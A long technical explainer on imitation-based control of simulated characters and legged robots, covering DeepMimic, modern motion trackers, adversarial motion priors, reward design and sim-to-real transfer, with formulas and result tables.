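A return of 0.985 means that the walk stayed very close to the clip for the whole test. It is strong evidence that the posture matched, since holding a single arm a radian away from its recorded position would have lowered the return far more, but it is weaker evidence about tremor. Because training maximized this same number, the only independent evidence that the gait looks natural is the videos and the researchers' own judgement that the undisturbed motion is nearly indistinguishable from the recording.

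For the Atlas robot, Peng and colleagues copied the humanoid's joint rotations unchanged and trained new policies. Retraining was essential because the humanoid's own running and backflip policies scored 0.013 and 0.014 on the Atlas body. Motion clips therefore transfer between bodies more easily than policies do.

Taylor and colleagues point out that DeepMimic needs the body's structure to match the recorded performer's. Where a joint had two axes on their robot but three in a person, they compared only the direction the limb pointed. No recordings exist for DeepMimic's T-Rex or dragon, so an animator made their clips.

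A clip can also guide training under conditions that differ from the recording. A humanoid given a clip of a landing on flat ground learned to land from a ledge two metres high. Another, given a clip of a straight walk along a balance beam, learned to turn to follow a winding one. Policies trained under the moon's gravity scored 0.792 for the spin-kick and 0.688 for the cartwheel. The walking humanoid stayed up when Peng and colleagues pushed its pelvis forward with 240 newtons for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of a 45-kilogram body by about 1.1 metres a second. It had never been pushed in training, and Peng and colleagues suspect that exploration noise had prepared it.

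### Hitting the target by the wrong motion

The imitation and task rewards can favour different motions, and Peng and colleagues measured this conflict in two experiments. In one, the humanoid imitates a baseball pitch while throwing a ball at a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away. In the other, it imitates a spin-kick while kicking a target that appears at a random place within reach. The task reward is $\exp(-4d^2)$ until the target is hit, where $d$ is the remaining distance to it in metres, and 1 afterwards. For each task, the researchers trained one policy with both rewards, one with only the imitation reward and one with only the task reward, and ran 100 trials of each policy.

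| Targets hit | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | 75% | 5% | 93% |
| Spin-kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |

The policy with the highest success rate on the throwing task ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. The task reward depends on the ball's distance to the target and not on how it gets there, so running is a good solution under that reward. The gap between 93% and 75% success is much wider than chance would produce in 100 trials, though retraining might shift both numbers.

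This looks like reward hacking, since carrying the ball seems to earn more task reward than pitching it. That is not quite proven, because the policy that pitched was also following a clip, and no experiment shows how often a policy could hit the target if it threw the ball in whatever way worked best.

The policy that runs has the higher success rate, but the researchers wanted a throw. The recorded clip specifies the throw, which neither the task reward nor the success rate does. When the style reward has a weight of 0.7, a policy that copies the pitch with a style reward of 0.43 earns about 0.3 from it, as much as a policy with a perfect task reward and no resemblance to the clip. A policy that runs and hits every target therefore earns less than one that imitates the pitch fairly well and sometimes misses.

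Imitating a clip can also help with the task, as it did for the kick. A policy trained with the task reward alone hit 55% of the targets using an awkward but workable strategy, while one trained with both rewards hit 99%. The spin-kick is a good way to reach a target at that height, but training was unlikely to discover it without the style reward to guide the search.

A policy trained only on imitation does badly on both tasks, because the recorded throw and kick are each aimed at one place, while the target moves from trial to trial. The policy trained with both rewards had to depart from the recording to hit the target, and the exponential terms tolerated this.

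### What limits the method

The phase variable advances at a fixed rate regardless of what happens to the body. If a push delays the humanoid's step by a quarter of a second, the target pose gets a fifth of a walking cycle ahead, and the policy loses reward until it catches up. A person who stumbles can take an extra step and continue from there. Peng and colleagues think adjustable timing would make recoveries look more natural.

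Each policy also covers few clips. One way to use several is to compute the style reward for each clip and keep the highest:

$$r^I_t = \max_{j=1,\dots,k}\ r^j_t$$

With one clip of straight walking and four of turns, the humanoid learned to follow a changing direction. Its motion matched the straight walk best while the direction stayed constant and one of the turns when it changed. But the clips had to be similar. After training on clips as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy might imitate only some of them, since it can earn the full style reward by following any one of them. A speed reward has the same weakness on a larger scale.

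To produce more varied skills, Peng and colleagues trained a separate policy for each clip and switched between the policies. The program favoured the policy whose value function predicted the highest return from the body's current state. When the humanoid fell, this rule led the program to choose a policy for getting up, with no special instruction to do so. They did not test any of these methods on a large library of motions.

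A clip may also be wrong for the situation. The Atlas robot learned to climb irregular stairs by imitating a walk on flat ground. Its normalized return was 0.808, but its gait was awkward. Peng and colleagues suspect that the flat walk was part of the cause, since people lift their knees and place their feet differently on stairs. With a style weight of 0.7, staying close to that walk increases the reward even though the walk does not suit the steps.

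Peng and colleagues still chose the style reward's four terms, their weights and the gains of the PD controllers by hand, and they note that the weights need some care. But they used the same style reward for every skill, from walking to backflips, whereas Yu and colleagues had to adjust theirs for each body and speed. Training took about two days per skill on an eight-core computer.

### Clip tracking in 2025 and 2026

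Tracking recorded motion is now a standard way to control humanoid robots, and current systems keep much of DeepMimic's structure. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to follow recordings several minutes long, including walks, dances, sprints and cartwheels. Their main reward has four equally weighted exponential terms, for the position, orientation, speed and turning speed of selected body parts. They add only three penalties, for bending joints too far, abrupt changes in command and the robot hitting itself.

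Liao and colleagues also changed the method to suit long recordings and a real robot. Their policy receives the clip's current joint angles and speeds, which indicate the moment in the clip, instead of a phase variable. DeepMimic compares positions in the world, so a body that drifts 30 centimetres off course loses almost the whole hands-and-feet term even if its gait is perfect. Liao and colleagues shift the target poses to match the robot's position and heading, so drift does not reduce the style reward. They end an episode when the robot falls or when its trunk, hands or feet stray too far from the clip.

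They also start episodes more often at moments where the robot tends to fail, which they find by dividing the recording into one-second pieces and tracking the failure rate in each. Without this, policies trained on three long recordings still failed in simulation after 30,000 training rounds, at moments such as a cartwheel. With it, the policies completed the recordings within 8,000 to 10,000 rounds.

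Sleiman and colleagues found that starting at random points in the clip was not enough for their most violent motions, such as a cartwheel that leads into a backflip, because the robot still fell too early to learn. They added a supporting force on the body that fades as tracking improves, similar to the forces Yu and colleagues used for walking. Simpler motions needed little or no support.

On the full-sized Atlas, Sleiman and colleagues' walk and jog had details that engineers rarely get from hand-written rewards: the foot rolled from heel to toe, the knee came close to straight, and the robot slowed from a jog to a stop without stamping. The average joint error was about 0.06 radians for the walk and 0.04 for the jog. They credit the recordings, a careful model of the motors and penalties against sudden movements, but no experiment separates the effects of the three. In simulation, a controller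 that plans with a physics model and does not learn tracked the same walk slightly more closely than a learned policy, with an error of 0.047 radians against 0.055. For plain walking, the natural look therefore probably comes more from the recording than from how the robot learns to follow it.

The restriction to a few clips has also eased. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy at NVIDIA on more than 100 million frames of recorded motion, using 128 graphics processors for a week. In simulation, its largest network completed 99.6% of 7,016 clips from types of motion it had never trained on. On the real G1 it completed 123 of 124 sequences, although the feet were off by 54 millimetres on average, compared with 29 in simulation. A motion counted as completed if the height of the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimetres of the recording, so the measure tests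 staying upright and roughly following the recording more than fine style.

Their training data also includes drunken and zombie walks, and more than 9,000 clips of people moving as if injured. The reward that removes an accidental limp will also teach a limp if the clip contains one, because it measures how closely the body matches the clip, not how natural the motion is.

Smaller laboratories can train general trackers too. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, trained a G1 policy on 11,151 motions in about 25 hours on one graphics card. In simulation, it completed all 1,024 test motions without a fall. They then changed one design choice at a time. Giving the policy the clip's joint angles without its joint speeds raised tracking errors by 7 to 15%. Removing the policy's memory of the last ten steps raised them by 10 to 50%, with the largest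 increases in the body's overall position and tilt.

Their reward also penalizes a stray arm less than DeepMimic's does. It averages the squared errors over the robot's 29 joints, so a shoulder joint that is off by one radian lowers the joint-angle term from 1 to about 0.68. Their reward's terms for limb position and orientation also fall. The same joint error lowers DeepMimic's pose term to 0.135. Averaging preserves some reward for improving the other joints when one is far off, but it also weakens the penalty for a persistent error in a single joint.

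All of these trackers need a target for every instant, but a robot that has to go somewhere new has no recording to follow. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second network that turns a command, such as a speed and direction, into 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of humanlike poses. It can replan every tenth of a second while the tracker follows the poses.

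## Adversarial motion priors: learning a style reward from recorded motion

A tracker follows one clip at a time, so something has to choose the clip. For a humanoid to walk up to a target and punch it, a program must decide at every moment which recording the body should follow and when to switch from a walk to a punch. Before 2021, animation systems usually left this to a motion planner, a separate program that selects or assembles the clips. People first had to sort and label the recordings for each task, and a poor choice by the planner limited how well the body could perform. In *AMP*, Peng, who had also led the work on DeepMimic, Ma and colleagues (2021) set out to do without the planner.

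The adversarial motion priors (AMP) method trains a neural network, called the discriminator, to tell recorded movements from those of the simulated body. A movement earns style reward if the discriminator scores it as similar to the recordings, whichever clip it resembles. Because the policy doesn't have to match a particular pose at a particular moment, it can use any part of the recordings, in any order, as the task requires.

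### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The idea comes from image generation, where one network produces pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from photographs. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied it to behaviour. In their method, GAIL, the discriminator receives a state $s$ and the command $a$ given in that state. Its output $D$, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. Training the discriminator minimizes

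$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

and the policy's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$. A pair with $D = 0.1$ earns 0.11 points, one with $D = 0.5$ earns 0.69, and one with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.30. The two networks train in turn, so as the policy's behaviour gets closer to the demonstrations, the discriminator has to pick up finer differences.

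Ho and Ermon showed that this process reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's pairs and the demonstrator's. This measure of difference is zero only when the policy visits the same states, and gives the same commands in them, equally often. Nobody has to choose error terms and multipliers by hand, as DeepMimic's reward requires. But Ho and Ermon knew the demonstrator's commands because it was another trained policy with the same body, whereas motion capture doesn't include commands to compare.

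### The first humanoids trained this way

Merel, Tassa and colleagues at DeepMind removed the commands from the discriminator's input in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017). They first tried this on a planar walker that imitated another trained walker, so that they could score the copy with the original's reward. Including the commands gave no benefit. They explain that, for most bodies, two successive states largely reveal the command that connects them.

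*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) proves that matching changes of state is equivalent to matching states and commands if different commands in the same state always lead to different next states. A humanoid comes close to this condition but does not always meet it. For example, many different torques leave a knee in the same place when it is pressed against its limit.

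Merel and colleagues then trained a humanoid with 56 joint angles on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking. At first the discriminator received the same inputs as the policy, including all the joint angles, and the arms moved with unnatural jerkiness. Joint angles may have constrained the arms poorly because small angle errors add up from the torso to the hand. The recordings were also noisy and did not obey the physics of the simulated body. When the discriminator received only the body's speed and rotation, and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, the researchers judged the motion dramatically better.

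The method also learned a drunken walk and a chicken-like walk from single clips of about ten seconds, though it failed on some other clips. With some random seeds, a body trained to get up from the floor stood up, fell over and stood up again. Merel and colleagues had no numerical measure of quality for the humanoid and relied on people watching the results.

Merel and colleagues also trained the humanoid to run forward with no imitation reward. When episodes began in random poses, it learned an extreme sideways skip. When they began in poses from the recordings, the gait was still awkward but looked much more natural, and the difference was reliable. The reward was the same in both cases, so the starting poses affected which gait training found. Merel and colleagues do not compare the returns of the two gaits, which would help show whether the skip was a local optimum or another gait that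 scored well.

### Why the results lagged behind tracking

An untrained humanoid moves nothing like a person, so the discriminator quickly learns to tell its movements from the recorded ones. Every movement the humanoid makes then gets a $D$ near 0 and almost no reward. If a bad movement has $D = 0.001$ and a slightly better one has $D = 0.002$, their rewards differ by only 0.001, which gives the policy little guidance. Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, also describe the reverse problem, in which a discriminator that has trained too little rewards crude copies and the policy stops improving.

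Training also took many steps. Merel and colleagues allowed up to 300 million for the humanoid, in 3,000 rounds of 100,000. Xu and Karamouzas ran the same method for 20 million steps, which was enough for their own method, but it did not work. In 2019, Peng and other colleagues had made the discriminator more stable, but their method needed a phase variable, so each policy could learn only one motion.

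### AMP's loss and reward

AMP splits the reward equally between the task and the style:

$$r_t = 0.5\,r^G_t + 0.5\,r^S_t$$

The task reward $r^G$ can be as simple as a score for moving at a given speed. The style reward $r^S$ depends only on the state before and after each time step, not on the goal.

Peng and colleagues dropped GAIL's output between 0 and 1. Their discriminator produces an unrestricted score, and training pushes this score toward 1 for recorded pairs of states and toward −1 for the policy's pairs:

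$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(D(s,s') - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[(D(s,s') + 1)^2\right]$$

This is the least-squares loss. It keeps the training signal from fading when the discriminator easily separates the two groups. The score then becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r^S = \max\left[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

A score of −0.9 gives a reward of 0.10 and a score of −0.8 gives 0.19, so a small improvement in a poor movement nearly doubles its reward.

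### What an ideal discriminator rewards

The loss determines the best possible score for every movement. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be how often a given pair of states occurs in the recordings and $p_{\text{policy}}$ how often it occurs in the policy's motion. The pair contributes $p_{\text{data}}(D-1)^2 + p_{\text{policy}}(D+1)^2$ to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

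$$p_{\text{data}}(D - 1) + p_{\text{policy}}(D + 1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}$$

Putting this into the reward gives

$$r^S = 1 - \left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}\right)^2$$

The style reward therefore depends on how often the policy makes a movement compared with how often it occurs in the recordings.

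| How often the policy makes the movement | $D$ | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never, though the recordings contain it | 1 | 1 |
| A third as often as in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| As often as in the recordings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Nine times as often | −0.8 | 0.19 |
| Often, though no recording contains it | −1 | 0 |

With an ideal discriminator, a perfect imitator receives a style reward of 0.75 at every step, and no policy can average more. The fraction in brackets, averaged over the policy's own movements, is at least one half, and it equals one half only when the policy's movements occur with the same frequencies as the recorded ones. Its square therefore averages at least one quarter.

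However, an average style reward of 0.75 does not mean that the imitation is good, because a discriminator that has learned nothing gives every movement a score of 0, which also earns 0.75. The style reward is thus a poor way to compare the naturalness of two policies, since each trained against its own discriminator.

Suppose a humanoid runs with its arms overhead, a posture that appears in none of the clips. An ideal discriminator gives it no style reward, so it gets only 0.5 points a step even at a perfect speed. A gait that matches the recordings gets 0.375 from style, so its total is higher as long as its task reward is above 0.25 out of 1. The 2017 humanoid's flailing reduced its reward by less than 1%, but here the same flailing would have to bring a very large gain in task reward to raise the total.

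An ideal discriminator would be useless early in training, though. The simulated body cannot repeat a person's motion exactly, so every movement would score −1 and earn no reward, however close it came. In practice, a neural network gives similar scores to similar inputs, so movements close to the recorded ones earn some reward. How close they must be depends on the discriminator's inputs and how sharply its score can change.

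### The features and the gradient penalty

For each of the two states, AMP's discriminator receives four kinds of information:

- the speed and turning speed of the pelvis
- the rotation of each joint
- the speed at which each joint turns
- the positions of the hands, feet and other end points.

The speeds of the pelvis and the positions of the end points are measured relative to the body and the direction it faces, so the discriminator receives the same input whether a walk heads north or east. The discriminator receives no information about the goal, so the recordings need no labels.

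Xu and Karamouzas also found that their discriminators did better with the positions and orientations of the limbs than with joint rotations alone, because the error in each joint can be small even when the whole pose looks quite different.

Because the discriminator receives joint speeds as input, shaking should reduce the reward much more than it does in DeepMimic. No recording of ordinary walking contains a joint that reverses direction at every time step, so an ideal discriminator would give that motion no style reward. Peng and colleagues did not measure shaking separately, so there is no figure for how well this works.

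A discriminator can also push a policy past the recordings. Suppose its score keeps rising as the arms swing faster, even beyond any recorded speed. The policy would then earn more by swinging its arms faster than any person, until the discriminator corrected the error, and training could go back and forth like this indefinitely. Peng and colleagues reduce the problem with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

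$$\frac{w_{gp}}{2}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\lVert \nabla D \rVert^2\right], \qquad w_{gp} = 10$$

The gradient $\nabla D$ measures how steeply the score changes as the features change, and the penalty applies only at recorded movements. A slope of 0.5 there adds 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the loss. For comparison, the least-squares loss is 2 for a discriminator that scores every movement 0, and 0 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. Because a steep slope at the recordings adds so much to the loss, the score has to level off around them, which also leaves more room for partial credit.

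### The training loop

Peng and colleagues trained the policy, the value function and the discriminator together. Each round has five steps:

1. Episodes start at random moments in the clips, as in DeepMimic. They usually end when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground, but not for tasks such as rolling or getting up.
2. The policy controls the body for 4,096 steps. At each step the program computes the discriminator's score, converts it to a style reward and adds the task reward.
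3. The program stores the new pairs of states in a replay buffer, which holds 100,000 pairs from recent rounds.
4. The discriminator trains on batches that combine 256 recorded pairs with 256 from the buffer.
5. The policy and the value function train on the new steps with PPO.

The buffer holds about 24 rounds, or nearly an hour of simulated motion. Without it, the discriminator could overfit to the latest batch. The buffer also makes $p_{\text{policy}}$ in the formula effectively an average over recent policies, so a fault that disappeared ten rounds ago should still score poorly if it returns. PPO's clipping limit is 0.02, a tenth of the usual value, which keeps the policy from changing much in one round.

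Each policy needed 100 to 300 million training steps, or 39 to 116 days of simulated time at 30 steps a second. Training took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. DeepMimic's walking policy took fewer steps, but it had only one clip to follow.

### One policy and many clips

The largest set of recordings contained 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, 434 seconds in all. Peng and colleagues used it to train a humanoid to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres a second. The humanoid walked at about 1 metre a second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran as the target approached 4.5. It also leaned into turns and slowed down before sharp changes of direction. The clips had no gait labels, and the program had no rule for switching gaits. The range of gaits came from the recordings, since humanoids trained only on walking clips never ran.

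For the target-hitting task, the recordings contained walks and punches but no clip of a person walking up to something and punching it. The humanoid learned to walk to the target and then punch it. Its task return was 0.73 out of a possible 1.

The humanoids learned some movements that were not in the recordings. With clips of people getting up added to the set, a humanoid that fell forward tucked into a roll so that it could get up sooner, which none of the clips showed. An ideal discriminator would have given new movements in the roll no style reward, so either the trained discriminator gave them some because they resembled the clips, or returning to the task faster made up for the lost style reward. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

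Peng and colleagues also trained a humanoid to walk in a given direction while raising its right hand to a given height. It learned to do both at once when trained on separate clips of walking and waving, but mostly ignored the hand target when trained only on walking clips. The reward formula predicts the second result, because raising the hand could add at most 0.25 points a step to the total, while departing from the recorded movements could lose up to 0.375 in style reward.

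### Natural and unnatural gaits with similar task returns

Peng and colleagues also trained policies on the same tasks using the task reward alone, without motion data. The AMP policies achieved comparable task returns, but their motion was much more lifelike. The researchers compared returns using learning curves and judged naturalness themselves from videos.

The task return therefore doesn't show which humanoid moves like a person. The comparison does help estimate how well a natural gait can score, which helps explain why odd gaits appear. The estimate is probably low, because half of the AMP policies' reward was for style. If they still did about as well at the task, the oddness of the other gaits in these experiments brought little or no extra task reward. This fits an underdetermined objective better than reward hacking, although the spread between runs could hide a small advantage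 for one gait. The baselines may also have been stuck in local optima.

The returns for different styles partly support the same reading. Humanoids that moved in a given direction scored 0.90 with ordinary locomotion clips, 0.89 with stealthy ones and 0.94 with a zombie walk, though the last two had an easier task because their target speed was fixed at 1 metre a second. When the humanoid dribbled a ball, the zombie style lowered the return from 0.78 to 0.60. A stiff, shambling gait is a handicap in some tasks, and in those the task reward favours some styles over others.

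Peng and colleagues also compared AMP with a method that trains one network to imitate recorded clips, then a second network to give it instructions for each task. Once the first network had trained for 300 million steps, this method learned the tasks faster than AMP. However, the motion was sometimes unnatural because the second network could give instructions unlike any the first had received while learning from the clips.

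### Accuracy against tracking a single clip

To measure how closely AMP can reproduce a motion, Peng and colleagues removed the task reward, trained each policy on a single clip, and compared the results with a DeepMimic-style tracker. They measured the average distance between each joint and its recorded position, relative to the pelvis. AMP has no phase variable, and its policy can move slightly faster or slower than the clip, so they first aligned the policy's motion with the clip in time.

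| Motion | Tracking error (m) | AMP error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Crawl | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Backflip | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Front-flip | 0.278 | 0.425 |
| Sideflip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Dog, trotting | 0.019 | 0.026 |

Tracking was more accurate on 18 of the 20 motions, and AMP was more accurate on the spin and the sideflip. The measure favours tracking because the tracker's reward directly scores distance from the clip. For the walk, AMP's average error of 3 centimetres is too small for the character to have been holding an arm overhead, and AMP achieved this without a hand-designed measure of pose error. The difference for running is larger and could come from a slightly different but natural stride or from a fault, but the average does not show which.

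The front-flip failed outright. The humanoid shuffled forward and avoided falling, much as DeepMimic's humanoid had made a small backward hop when it trained without random starting points. Peng and colleagues regard the shuffle as a local optimum, and the formula for the reward shows why it is hard to leave. Suppose that 60% of the clip shows the person on the ground and 40% shows them in the air. A policy that copies only the movements on the ground makes each of them 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as often as the recording does. With an ideal discriminator it earns

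$$1 - \left(\frac{1.67}{1 + 1.67}\right)^2 = 0.61$$

at every step, compared with 0.75 for a complete flip. The shuffle gives up less than a fifth of the reward, while a failed attempt to flip ends the episode.

Unlike some trackers, AMP cannot end an episode when the body strays too far from the clip, because it doesn't prescribe a pose for each moment. This freedom lets it combine many clips and may also help when something disturbs the body. When Xu and Karamouzas threw cubes at the torso of a walking humanoid, their policy, which also has no phase variable, stayed up longer than a tracking policy that had to keep pace with its clip after every hit. The two policies also differed in their networks and training, so the missing phase variable may not account for the whole difference.

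### Removing the parts one at a time

When Peng and colleagues trained versions of AMP with parts removed, removing the gradient penalty did the most damage. Performance swung widely during training, the policy learned many skills much more slowly, and the final motion had visible faults. Xu and Karamouzas, working at the same time with a different loss, saw an even stronger effect. Without a gradient penalty, their discriminators separated recorded motion from the policy's motion so easily that the reward stayed very low and the policy learned almost nothing.

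Removing the joint and body speeds from the features caused a subtler failure, in which a humanoid that was supposed to roll along the ground held a fixed pose there instead. In principle, the speeds could be computed from the two successive poses that the discriminator receives, but these differ only slightly. A joint turning at 1 radian a second moves only 0.033 radians in a thirtieth of a second. A penalty on steep changes in the score probably makes such a small difference hard to use, so a still body and a rolling body get nearly the same score. When speed is a feature, the moving joint differs from a still one by 1 instead of 0.033, which is much easier to detect.

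Xu and Karamouzas reached the opposite conclusion about speeds. Adding them made training harder, because a PD controller cannot easily match the recorded speed at each instant, so the discriminators rejected motion that looked right but did not match those speeds. However, their discriminators received five successive poses, from which speeds are easier to work out, so the value of speed features seems to depend on the rest of the design.

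The least-squares loss does not fully prevent the discriminator from telling recorded motion from the robot's too easily. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2022) adapted AMP to Solo 8, a small four-legged robot. A person carried the robot through each movement by hand, so the recordings contained the motion of the trunk but not of the legs. In simulation, the robot trained with the least-squares loss learned to leap and to move in a wave, but not to stand on its hind legs or do a backflip. Li and colleagues point out that AMP's reward is zero for every score below −1, so bad and very bad movements receive the same reward. Their own loss, based on a different distance measure called the Wasserstein distance, has no such floor, and the robot trained with it learned all four motions.

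This was a harder test than AMP was designed for. Li and colleagues had no task reward to guide the robot, and they could not start episodes mid-movement because they did not know the positions of the legs. They conclude that the least-squares loss suits cases in which the robot can physically perform the desired motion.

### Faults that take longer than two states to appear

AMP's discriminator scores pairs of states a thirtieth of a second apart, so it cannot compare one step with the next. Suppose half of the recordings show brisk walking with long steps and half show slow walking with short steps. A humanoid could limp by taking long steps with its left leg and short steps with its right, and nearly every pair of states would still match something in the recordings, as long as the changes between long and short steps looked like a person speeding up or slowing down.

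The discriminator could still partly detect the limp, because the humanoid takes long left steps twice as often as they appear in the recordings. An ideal discriminator would give those movements a score of −1/3 and a reward of 0.56, instead of 0.75. But a policy that limped on the left in half of its episodes and on the right in the other half would match all the frequencies and still receive 0.75. A mirror-symmetric policy that keeps whichever foot it started with in front could do this. This example follows from the formula and is not an observed fault, since Peng and colleagues did not measure symmetry. Recordings of one even gait at one speed would leave much less room for such a limp.

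Later and parallel work lengthened the window for other reasons. Li and colleagues wanted to stop a policy from repeating a short part of a movement that happened to score well. They tried windows of two, four and eight states on the standing task, with demonstrations from a trained policy. Longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly improved the result. With handmade demonstrations, longer windows had no clear benefit and sometimes prevented the robot from learning a motion that it could learn with a shorter one. Li and colleagues suggest that longer windows may cause trouble because they make the discriminator stronger, and a discriminator that is too strong gives the policy little guidance.

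One compromise is to use two window lengths. *Robust Motion In-betweening* (2021), which fills in the motion between given poses without simulating physics, uses one discriminator on two-frame windows and another on ten-frame windows.

These windows are still short compared with a stride. The five poses that Xu and Karamouzas used cover 0.13 seconds, and the longest window Li and colleagues used, 16 states at 50 per second, covers 0.3 seconds. DeepMimic's 1.26-second walking clip contains one step with each leg. A discriminator would need a window about four times as long as the 0.3-second one to compare the left step directly with the right.

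## Motion priors on real robots

Peng and colleagues trained their AMP characters only in simulation, where a shaking gait is ugly but harmless. The same gait can damage a real robot. It may also fail to move the robot forward, because it depends on details that the simulator gets wrong.

### Why a shaking gait fails on hardware

Simulators often model a joint as an ideal source of torque or a simplified servo, but real actuators (the motors and their gears) are more complicated. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) lists friction, backlash (play in the gears), flexible parts, torque limits, and delays. These effects barely change a slow stride, but they can stop a tremor from working as it did in simulation.

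If a policy acts 50 times a second and the motor responds 20 milliseconds late, a leg that swings once a second runs 2% of a cycle behind, which the robot can correct. But a joint whose command reverses at every decision is always pushed in the direction opposite to the current command. If the simulated robot relied on timing those pushes to its foot contacts, the real robot will push at the wrong moments. To prepare for delays of this size, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PALO*, trained the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds.

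Backlash also reduces how much of a tremor reaches the limb, because when the motor reverses, it has to cross the gap between the gear teeth before the limb moves. In the earlier example, a joint that changed direction at 60 decisions a second moved only 0.4 degrees, so backlash of a few tenths of a degree would absorb most of the motion.

Other odd gaits depend on hard impacts or on torques that a real motor can't produce. According to Sleiman and colleagues, computer graphics researchers often ignore limits on torque and speed, which makes aggressive motions easier to learn, but many of these motions are impossible on a robot. For Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, an existing motor model was good enough for most movements, but a triple backflip required modeling the robot's power limit, magnetic saturation in the motors and transmission losses.

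The usual defence is domain randomization, which gives every simulated robot slightly different physics. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), varied the ground friction from 0.5 to 1.25, added sensor noise, and pushed the robots every 10 seconds, changing their speed by up to 1 metre a second. They also used a neural network to calculate the torques from their robot's spring-loaded motors, which are hard to model with formulas.

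Randomization, like the varied terrain in the 2017 experiments, lowers the average return of a gait that works in only one setting, such as at one friction value. But a policy can still exploit an error that all the simulated robots share, such as a flaw in the contact solver. Sleiman and colleagues also warn that too much variation makes policies overly cautious or aggressive.

Randomization also covers only what engineers thought to vary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three ways of training policies for the humanoid TOCABI. Under normal conditions in a second simulator, the policies all followed speed commands about equally well. When the test added joint stiffness, two of the three runs trained with ordinary randomization collapsed, and the third had a speed of 0.00 metres a second. A policy that performs well in simulation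 can therefore fail because its training left out one property of the joints, whether or not its gait looks natural.

### A dog's gait on a four-legged robot

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a motion prior could produce gaits that work on a real A1. The task was to follow a commanded speed and turning rate. During training, the program drew forward speeds at random between −1 and 2 metres a second, sideways speeds up to 0.3 metres a second, and turning rates up to 1.57 radians a second. The task reward was

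$$r^G = w_v \exp\left(-\lVert \hat v - v\rVert\right) + w_\omega \exp\left(-|\hat\omega - \omega|\right)$$

where $\hat v$ and $\hat\omega$ are the commanded velocity and turning rate, $v$ and $\omega$ are the actual ones, and $w_v$ and $w_\omega$ are weights. Escontrela and colleagues compared three conditions: this task reward alone, the task reward with Rudin and colleagues' 13 hand-written style terms, and the task reward with an adversarial motion prior.

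The prior came from 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. After retargeting the recordings to the A1, Escontrela and colleagues trained a discriminator with AMP's loss and gradient penalty. The total reward was

$$r = 0.35\,r^G + 0.65\,r^S$$

so style counted for more than in the original AMP, which weighted the two equally. Training ran 5,280 simulated robots in parallel for 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated time, and took 16 hours on one graphics card. That is at least 13 times as many steps as the AMP characters needed.

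The table gives average results in simulation. For cost of transport, lower is better.

| | 0.4 m/s command | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed reached (m/s)** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| With 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| With motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
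| With 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| With motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The policy trained on the task reward alone made the robot vibrate its legs, and Escontrela and colleagues tested it only in simulation because they judged it too violent for the real robot. Multiplying its cost of transport by speed and gravitational acceleration gives a mechanical power of about 55 watts per kilogram of robot at the slowest commanded speed and 81 at the fastest. Power rises by less than half while speed quadruples, so most of the energy probably goes into the vibration. With the motion prior, the robot used about 4 watts per kilogram at the slowest speed and 18 at the fastest.

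For domain randomization, they varied friction from 0.35 to 1.65, the mass of the trunk by up to 1 kilogram and the motor gains by up to 15%, and changed the robot's speed at random moments. Their description of the training suggests they did this in all three conditions. If so, it did not prevent the vibration.

The robot with the motion prior was 4 to 10% slower than commanded. One reason may be that small speed errors lower the reward only slightly. If $w_v$ is 1, as in the hand-written reward, a shortfall of 0.08 metres a second lowers the total by about 0.027 points. A style reward only 0.04 higher makes up for this, so the robot could earn more reward by moving at a speed closer to the dog's.

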